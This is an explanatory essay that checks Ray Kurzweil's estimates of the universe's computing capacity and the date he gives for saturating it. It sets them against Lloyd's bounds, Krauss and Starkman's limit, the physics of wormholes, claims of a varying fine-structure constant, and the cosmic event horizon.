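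Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, a paper from 2001, does have a 10^90, but it is a number of bits. He set out to find how many operations all the matter in the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. With ρ for the density of matter and t for the age of the universe, the energy within reach of light is roughly ρc² times a volume of (ct)³. Dividing by ħ, the reduced Planck constant, gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

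operations ≈ ρ · c^5 · t^4 / ħ ≈ 10^120

Lloyd drops small numerical factors throughout, so the result is accurate to within about a factor of ten. Ten billion years is 3 × 10^17 seconds, which makes the average rate about 3 × 10^102 operations per second. This agrees well enough with the 10^103 from counting atoms, since Lloyd's rough volume is smaller than the volume that holds 10^80 atoms.

This result simplifies because the universe is close to its critical density, at which galaxies have just enough speed to keep moving apart for ever. That density is about 1/(Gt²), where G is the gravitational constant. Substituting it gives (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important.

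The 10^90 bits come from a separate calculation of memory, in which Lloyd imagined turning all the matter into radiation, as with the ultimate laptop. Matter in the universe is spread so thinly that the radiation would be only about 19 degrees above absolute zero. Each hydrogen atom would become more than a hundred billion photons, so a single particle can account for 10^10 bits or more. Kurzweil explains the 10^10 by the particle's position, trajectory and spin, which makes it sound as if the atoms could stay intact.

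Kurzweil probably used Lloyd's figure for memory as a figure for speed. In his 2002 talk he had correctly reported Lloyd's 10^90 as bits, but in the book he gives both 10^90 cps and 10^90 bits in the same paragraph. Note 98 repeats both the method and the result, so the cps figure isn't a misprint. The note cites Lloyd's 2000 paper on the ultimate laptop, but Lloyd told Edge that he began working on the universe's capacity only after writing that paper.

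The same error affects two other numbers. Kurzweil multiplies 10^90 cps by the universe's age of 10^17 seconds and concludes that the universe has performed at most 10^107 calculations, whereas Lloyd's figure is 10^120. Kurzweil also says that using 0.01 percent of the universe's matter and energy would still allow 10^86 cps, but the corrected figure is 10^99 cps.

The mistake makes Kurzweil's claim more cautious than it needed to be. Cold matter at Lloyd's 10^40 would give the universe about 10^93 operations per second, so a thousandth of the matter could reach 10^90 without any of it becoming a fireball. 10^90 is a reasonable target for a civilisation with access to the whole universe, but it is neither the maximum nor Lloyd's estimate of speed.

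Lloyd expected humanity's computing, even at its eventual maximum, to remain far below the figures for the universe as a whole. He estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers in the world had performed 10^31 operations in the previous two years.

### The holographic estimate

Kurzweil mentions a still larger number, 10^120 bits, from the holographic principle. The idea comes from black holes, whose entropy depends on their surface area and not their volume. Squeezing ever more information into a region takes ever more energy, until the region becomes a black hole and can hold no more. The most that any region can store therefore depends on the area around it. To get the number of bits, Lloyd divides the area by the square of the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. For the universe this comes to about 10^120. (Kurzweil says to divide by the square of the Planck constant, but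 that isn't a length.)

Lloyd warns that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has. Kurzweil is also cautious and doubts that there is enough matter to encode so much. But he then treats the result as "up-to-thirty additional powers of ten" on top of 10^90 cps. The holographic principle limits storage, so it does not increase computing speed. When Lloyd included the energy of gravity in his count of operations, the total only doubled.

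Later estimates of storage are slightly higher. In *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity*, the physicist Paul Davies puts the limit at 10^122 bits, growing as the square of the universe's age while more matter comes into view. He argues in *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* that the limit can never exceed the entropy of the final horizon if dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant.

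### A limit on all future computing

Lloyd estimated how much computing the universe has already done. In *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, Ćirković and Radujkov looked for a thermodynamic limit on future computing. They start from a view close to Kurzweil's, that nobody can predict the universe's far future in detail without accounting for intelligence, but they insist that intelligence must still obey thermodynamics.

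Krauss and Starkman derived the best-known limit of this kind in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), published a year before Kurzweil's book. They assume that dark energy stays constant, so distances between far-apart galaxies grow exponentially. Anything farther away than c/H, where H is the expansion rate, is then permanently out of contact.

Krauss and Starkman imagine self-replicating machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, converting matter into radiation and sending it back to a central computer. Radiation from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The expansion of the universe stretches the remaining radiation on its way, which removes seven eighths of its energy. The computer therefore receives 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, equivalent to 4 × 10^50 kilograms of matter. Allowing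 for the matter that still slows the expansion today would roughly double this energy, but they use the simpler figure.

Next they work out the minimum energy needed to process each bit. A horizon of this kind gives off a faint glow at about 3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and no computer can stay colder than that without using energy. From the minimum energy per bit at this temperature, they find that the central computer can process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits in the whole future of the universe. If the machines instead compute where they are and send back only their results, the total is about a sixth as large, because each machine has a limited time before it loses contact.

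The result resembles Lloyd's 10^120 largely because H is roughly one divided by the age of the universe, which makes both numbers the square of that age in Planck times, apart from modest factors. *A Computational Anthropic Principle* (2010) calls the newer calculation slightly more refined than Lloyd's. Only the version with scattered computers uses the Margolus–Levitin theorem, although the paper says that both calculations rest on it. Jordan's objection to that use of the theorem therefore doesn't affect the main bound.

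Reversible computing is a more serious problem for the bound. Krauss and Starkman assume that processing every bit uses energy, but a reversible computer needs to use energy only to erase bits. Kurzweil could fairly say that they have limited erasures rather than calculations. They also get the same number by calculating the most information the harvested energy could store. That limits how many results a civilisation could keep at one time, but not how many steps it could take to find them. The horizon's glow would also cause errors, and even a reversible computer would have to erase bits to correct them.

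The bound also depends heavily on whether dark energy changes over time. If dark energy grew stronger, the limit would be much tighter, and scattered computers would do better than a central one, by a factor of as much as ten billion in one case that Krauss and Starkman considered. If dark energy faded away, there would be no permanent horizon, and their argument would no longer apply.

None of this rules out Kurzweil's 10^90 cps, because the bound limits total computation, not speed. Even if each calculation used one bit of that total, a computer running at 10^90 cps would take about 4 × 10^22 years to reach the bound. The bound does rule out endless exponential growth. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's Law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They don't show their calculation, but 600 years at 18 months per doubling is 400 doublings, a factor of 2.6 × 10^120, so they seem to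 have started from a single bit. Starting from Lloyd's figure of 10^31 operations for the computers of 2001 shortens the time to about 440 years.

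## When the universe would be saturated

Krauss and Starkman calculated that exponential growth in computing could last at most 600 years. Kurzweil expects it to reach the universe's limit in the twenty-second century, because he projects the growth rate itself to keep rising. He gets this date by extending his curve until the projected computing equals his estimate of the universe's total capacity. He assumes that whoever builds the computers can reach the matter in time.

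### Following the curve past 2100

Kurzweil's curve reaches 10^69 cps for a trillion dollars in 2100. Beyond that he says only that it saturates the universe "well before the end of the twenty-second century". The formula in his 2001 essay supplies the missing steps. With spending fixed at a trillion dollars a year, it gives these dates:

| Total speed (cps) | What the figure represents | Year |
|---|---|---|
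| 10^70 | Bottom of his range for the solar system | 2103 |
| 10^80 | Top of that range | 2114 |
| 10^90 | His figure for the universe | 2123 |
| 10^103 | The universe at the hot computer's limit | 2134 |
| 10^120 | His figure plus the "thirty additional powers of ten" | 2146 |

His mistake about the universe's capacity changes the date by only eleven years, because the formula has computing growing about tenfold a year by the 2120s. An error in the growth rate would change the date much more. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measures for AI chips, a trillion dollars would not buy 10^90 bit operations per second until around 2400.

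In a 2006 review of the book for *Nature*, the physicist Paul Davies objected that exponential growth never lasts and told readers to be very skeptical of the speculation. Kurzweil accepts the general point, but his own limits on how much matter can compute suggest that growth would stop sooner than he expects.

At Kurzweil's cold limit of 10^42 cps per kilogram, the 10^60 cps that $1,000 is supposed to buy in 2100 would require 10^18 kilograms of computer, about a fifth of the mass of the Earth's atmosphere. The $1,000 would have to cover mining the material, building the computer and powering it, at a trillion tonnes per dollar. The heavier elements outside the Sun could provide the full 10^69 cps only if each kilogram ran at six times his cold limit, or 600 times Lloyd's.

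Hot computers would need only 10^19 kilograms of matter, but at Lloyd's estimate of roughly one Sun's power per kilogram, they would use the output of 100 million Milky Ways. Cold computers made of hydrogen would need 10^27 kilograms, half the mass of Jupiter. Lifting that much hydrogen out of Jupiter's gravity would take the Sun's entire output for a century or more, unless the builders fused some of it for power.

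Lloyd made his own estimate in the paper that Kurzweil cites. He compared a laptop of 2000, which performed 10^10 operations per second, with the ultimate laptop and found a gap of about forty orders of magnitude. He wrote that Moore's Law would close the gap in 250 years if it held that long. But he called it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and thought it "highly unlikely" that it could be extrapolated that far.

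Lloyd's extrapolation puts the ultimate laptop around 2250, while Kurzweil's formula reaches 10^50 cps per $1,000 around 2090. The dates refer to slightly different things, because Lloyd was describing a one-kilogram machine and Kurzweil was describing what $1,000 would buy, which might be more than a kilogram. Most of the 160-year gap arises because Lloyd kept the doubling time at about two years, while Kurzweil's shrinks to four months by 2100.

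### Why the date needs a way round light

On the curve, computing grows from 10^80 to 10^90 cps in nine years. That would require ten billion solar systems instead of one, but light from the Sun reaches only about ten other stars in that time.

Expansion at the speed of light can't keep up with exponential growth for long. The volume within reach grows as the cube of the time, so after a century of expansion the next tenfold increase takes another 115 years, while staying on the exponential curve would require it in one year.

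Kurzweil rules out two apparent ways around the speed-of-light limit. He notes that quantum entanglement transmits only randomness, even though measuring one entangled particle seems to affect its partner instantly. He also notes that the expansion of space carries no messages, even though it makes distant galaxies recede faster than light. The remaining possibilities are wormholes and a change in the speed of light itself.

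### Wormholes

A wormhole is a tunnel between two distant places. A traveller inside it never outruns light, but can still arrive before light that takes the longer route outside. Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever described in 1988 how an advanced civilisation might make one. Quantum theory suggests that empty space constantly produces tiny wormholes. The civilisation would enlarge one, hold it open, and carry one end to the destination on a spacecraft.

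In Kurzweil's example, the craft flies to the star Vega, 25 light-years away, at 99.995 percent of the speed of light. At that speed its clocks run a hundred times slower than clocks on Earth, so the trip takes the crew three months. Clocks at the two mouths stay synchronized when compared through the tunnel, so someone on Earth could walk through after three months and come out at Vega.

By Earth's calendar the craft still takes 25 years, so the traveller comes out nearly 25 years in the future. Similarly, people on Earth might step through to a distant galaxy before 2200, but by that galaxy's clocks the machines would have arrived billions of years later. Bringing the travelling mouth back to Earth would make a time machine, which many physicists take as a sign that something must prevent it.

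To reach a galaxy ten billion light-years away within a century of its own time, a craft must also travel fast enough to slow its clocks by a factor of at least 100 million. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) points out that the energy of the launch and of each collision with dust rises in proportion to that factor. At 100 million, each hydrogen nucleus would hit the craft with over ten thousand times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider.

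Holding the wormhole open is harder still. Light rays converge as they enter a wormhole and spread apart as they leave, so something in the middle has to push them apart. Ordinary matter can't do this, because its gravity pulls light rays together. In general relativity, it takes negative energy, meaning an energy density below that of empty space. Kurzweil mentions adding energy and using superconducting spheres, but doesn't mention that the energy has to be negative.

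Quantum theory does allow some. Two metal plates placed very close together have slightly negative energy between them, and Morris, Thorne and Yurtsever based their design on this effect. But physicists have also found limits, known as quantum inequalities, on how much negative energy can last for how long. For the simplest kind of field in open space, the average energy density over a time τ obeys

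energy density ≥ −3ħ / (32π² · c³ · τ⁴)

Doubling the time cuts the permitted amount sixteenfold. Over a nanosecond, it is less than 10^-25 joules per cubic metre.

Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman applied these limits to wormholes in 1996, nine years before Kurzweil's book. They found that a wormhole must either be far smaller than an atom or have its negative energy confined to an extremely thin layer. For a tunnel one metre in radius, the layer could be only about a millionth as thick as a proton. Matt Visser, whose designs Kurzweil cites, estimated that such a tunnel would need as much negative energy as ten billion stars emit in a year.

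Kurzweil's machines would need a tunnel only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. The energy requirement shrinks in proportion to the radius, but a one-micron tunnel would still take as much as ten thousand Suns emit in a year. Visser and others later found tunnel shapes that need much less in total, but limits like Ford and Roman's severely constrain those too. These limits don't completely prove that such tunnels are impossible, because physicists derived them mainly for fields that don't interact.

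In 2021 Juan Maldacena and Alexey Milekhin used a speculative theory with an extra dimension to describe a wormhole that a person could survive crossing. The trip would feel to the traveller as if it took less than a second, but to an outside observer it would take longer than light needs to cover the same distance through ordinary space.

Kurzweil also mentions David Hochberg and Thomas Kephart's suggestion that wormholes formed in the early universe and still exist. Using them would not require carrying a mouth anywhere, but nobody has found such a wormhole.

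### Changing the speed of light

Kurzweil's other hope rests on the fine-structure constant, the pure number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Its formula is

α = e² / (4πε₀ħc)

where e is the charge of the electron, ε₀ is a constant describing electric fields in empty space, and c is the speed of light. If α fell and everything else stayed the same, c must have risen.

One piece of his evidence comes from Oklo in Gabon, where a natural uranium deposit ran as a nuclear reactor two billion years ago. Samarium in the rock absorbed neutrons at a rate that is very sensitive to α, and that rate can be worked out from the isotopes left behind. In 2004, Steve Lamoreaux and Justin Torgerson concluded that α had fallen by at least 4.5 parts in 10^8 since the reactor ran. The other piece is a 2001 study by John Webb and colleagues of how gas clouds absorb the light of 68 distant quasars.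 The spacing of the absorption lines suggested that α had been about 7 parts in a million smaller in the distant past.

By Kurzweil's reasoning, the Oklo result means that light has sped up and the quasar result means that it has slowed down. The results cover different periods, so both could be true, but neither supports the other.

Neither result has held up well. Lamoreaux co-wrote a 2006 reanalysis that used more realistic models of the reactor and found a range that includes no change. Astronomers later found distortions in the wavelength scales of the spectrographs behind the quasar results. A 2022 measurement of one bright quasar with a better instrument gave a change of 1.3 parts per million, with an uncertainty just as large.

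Atomic clocks test whether α is changing now. German researchers compared two kinds of ytterbium clock and reported in 2021 a drift of 1.0 × 10^-18 a year, give or take 1.1 × 10^-18. A steady change matching the Oklo claim would be about twenty times larger. The clocks can't rule out a change that stopped long ago.

Even a confirmed change in α would not show that signals can travel faster, because the charge of the electron could have changed instead, and measuring α alone can't distinguish the two. The title of one paper Kurzweil cites, *Is It e or Is It c?*, refers to this ambiguity. If c did account for the whole Oklo change, light would have sped up by 13 metres per second in two billion years, whereas reaching ten billion stars in nine years takes more than a thousand times the speed of light.

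### Who should judge what is possible

Kurzweil's general answer to objections of this kind is that the test is whether a civilisation trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than ours could do these things, not whether today's scientists could. He adds that engineers often take a subtle effect and greatly amplify it.

Kurzweil's answer works well against practical difficulties. He cites early experts who thought jet aircraft were infeasible and were wrong because engines improved. The answer works less well against a law of nature, because greater intelligence can find a design only if one exists. Physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity, so a cleverer civilisation may either find a loophole or prove that there is none.

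Frank Tipler, a physicist who also expects intelligence to take over the universe, disputed the point with Kurzweil in an exchange published by Terasem Journals. Kurzweil suggested wormholes or a changing speed of light, and Tipler replied that these "definitely contradict the laws of physics as they are now understood". He added that even super-intelligent machines cannot repeal those laws. Tipler's objection is too strong for wormholes, which general relativity permits if the negative energy is available, but it is fair for engineering a new speed of light.

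Kurzweil's view of extraterrestrials also counts against his bet. He argues that any civilisation would start spreading at the speed of light within a few centuries of inventing computers, and that since none has arrived, humans are probably the first. He allows that others may exist too far away for their light to have reached us. But if every advanced civilisation finds a way around the speed of light, distance no longer explains their absence, and humans would have to be first in a far larger region, perhaps the whole universe.

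### Spreading at the speed of light

Without a shortcut, Kurzweil proposes sending out swarms of microscopic self-replicating machines. A few would settle around another star, build copies of themselves from carbon and other elements found there, and receive further software by radio or laser. He expects them to travel at very nearly the speed of light.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out in detail how a civilization could spread to other galaxies. It would spend a few decades taking Mercury apart to make solar collectors around the Sun, then launch probes directly at other galaxies. About six hours of the Sun's output would power the launches. Stopping would be harder, because each probe would have to carry fuel to slow itself down. They considered speeds of 50, 80 and 99 percent of the speed of light. The fastest probes would reach about four billion galaxies and the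 slowest just over 100 million, partly because a coasting craft loses speed as space expands.

By Kurzweil's own numbers, the Milky Way alone has enough stars to reach 10^90 cps. Light from the Sun can reach all of them within 100,000 years, so even at this pace the goal would not take billions of years. His "billions of years" applies to filling the universe, or to reaching 10^90 cps with machines that have to run cold. At his 10^69 cps per solar system, 10^90 takes 10^21 systems, and Ord estimates that light leaving today could ever reach between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

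### The cosmic event horizon

That number is finite because the expansion of space is speeding up. To measure how far a signal can get, cosmologists use today's distances between galaxies and divide out the later expansion. If a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to now, a signal sent today can reach galaxies out to a present distance of

r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the end of time

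When a(t) grows exponentially, each later year adds less than the one before, and the total never passes a fixed value. Ord calculates 16.5 billion light-years. This is the cosmic event horizon. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, so the share still within reach is

(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percent. In galaxies, that is roughly 20 billion out of 400 billion. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the horizon. We see them by light they gave off long ago and will never see them as they are today.

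Kurzweil says that if nobody can get round the speed of light, "we will be limited to our light cone within the universe". A light cone is the set of places and times that light from here can reach, so strictly this takes the horizon into account. But he doesn't say how little of the universe the light cone contains, and in the same sentence he says that saturating the universe will take billions of years. Because of the horizon, 95 percent of what we can see is permanently out of reach of machines limited to the speed of light, so they can never saturate it. A spacecraft carrying a wormhole mouth can't reach it either.

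"Billions of years" is also a somewhat low estimate for the part that can be reached. Ord calculates that explorers travelling at the speed of light would get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90 percent within 60 billion and 99 percent within 100 billion. At a tenth of that speed, they could only ever reach a thousandth as much matter. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, but there is little reason to hurry, because waiting a million years loses only about 0.02 percent of the total.

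The horizon does not rule out 10^90 cps. Ord's figures imply about 3 × 10^52 kilograms of matter within reach. He warns that 98 percent of it is dark matter or extremely thin gas that may be impossible to use. The remaining 6 × 10^50 kilograms could still perform 6 × 10^90 operations per second at Lloyd's cold limit if all of it became computers.

Those computers could not work as one machine, because only those in the nearest 2 billion galaxies, within half the horizon's radius, could send results home. After about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies permanently loses contact with all the others.

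A civilisation might not want to compute at top speed, because erasing bits takes less energy at lower temperatures. In 500 billion years the background radiation that fills space will be a trillion times colder than today. Ord suggests that a civilisation could gather its matter, wait for this cooling, and then compute slowly, doing up to a trillion times as much computation with the same energy. Other researchers dispute the advantage, and hardware may not work at such low temperatures.

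### If dark energy is changing

All these distances assume that dark energy stays constant. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) tested this with a survey of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Sound waves in the early universe left a standard spacing between galaxies, and measuring it at different distances shows how fast space was expanding at different times. Combined with measurements of supernovae and the Big Bang's leftover radiation, the data favoured dark energy that has weakened recently. The preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue, but physicists usually require five before claiming a discovery.

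The evidence since then is mixed. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports further support for evolving dark energy from a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovas. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), another result this year shifted some of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested in 2025 that the expansion is not accelerating at all, a claim that Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects.

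The horizon depends on the future value of w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1. Ord explains that if w settles between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached. If w stays above −1/3, that limit disappears. In one of the DESI team's fits, w is about −0.75 today and rising. If the fitted formula continued to hold, w would pass −1/3 once the distances between galaxies had grown by about half. But the team fitted the formula to observations of the past, and it may not hold in the future.

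Fading dark energy could make Kurzweil's slower forecast more achievable by letting machines get to galaxies that now seem unreachable. It would not make saturation before 2200 more achievable, because the galaxies would still be millions or billions of light-years away.

In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse. A collapse would fit Tipler's scenario better than Kurzweil's. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler proposes an alternative to faster-than-light travel that relies on a collapsing universe, in which light has time to cross the shrinking space repeatedly and no region stays out of contact.
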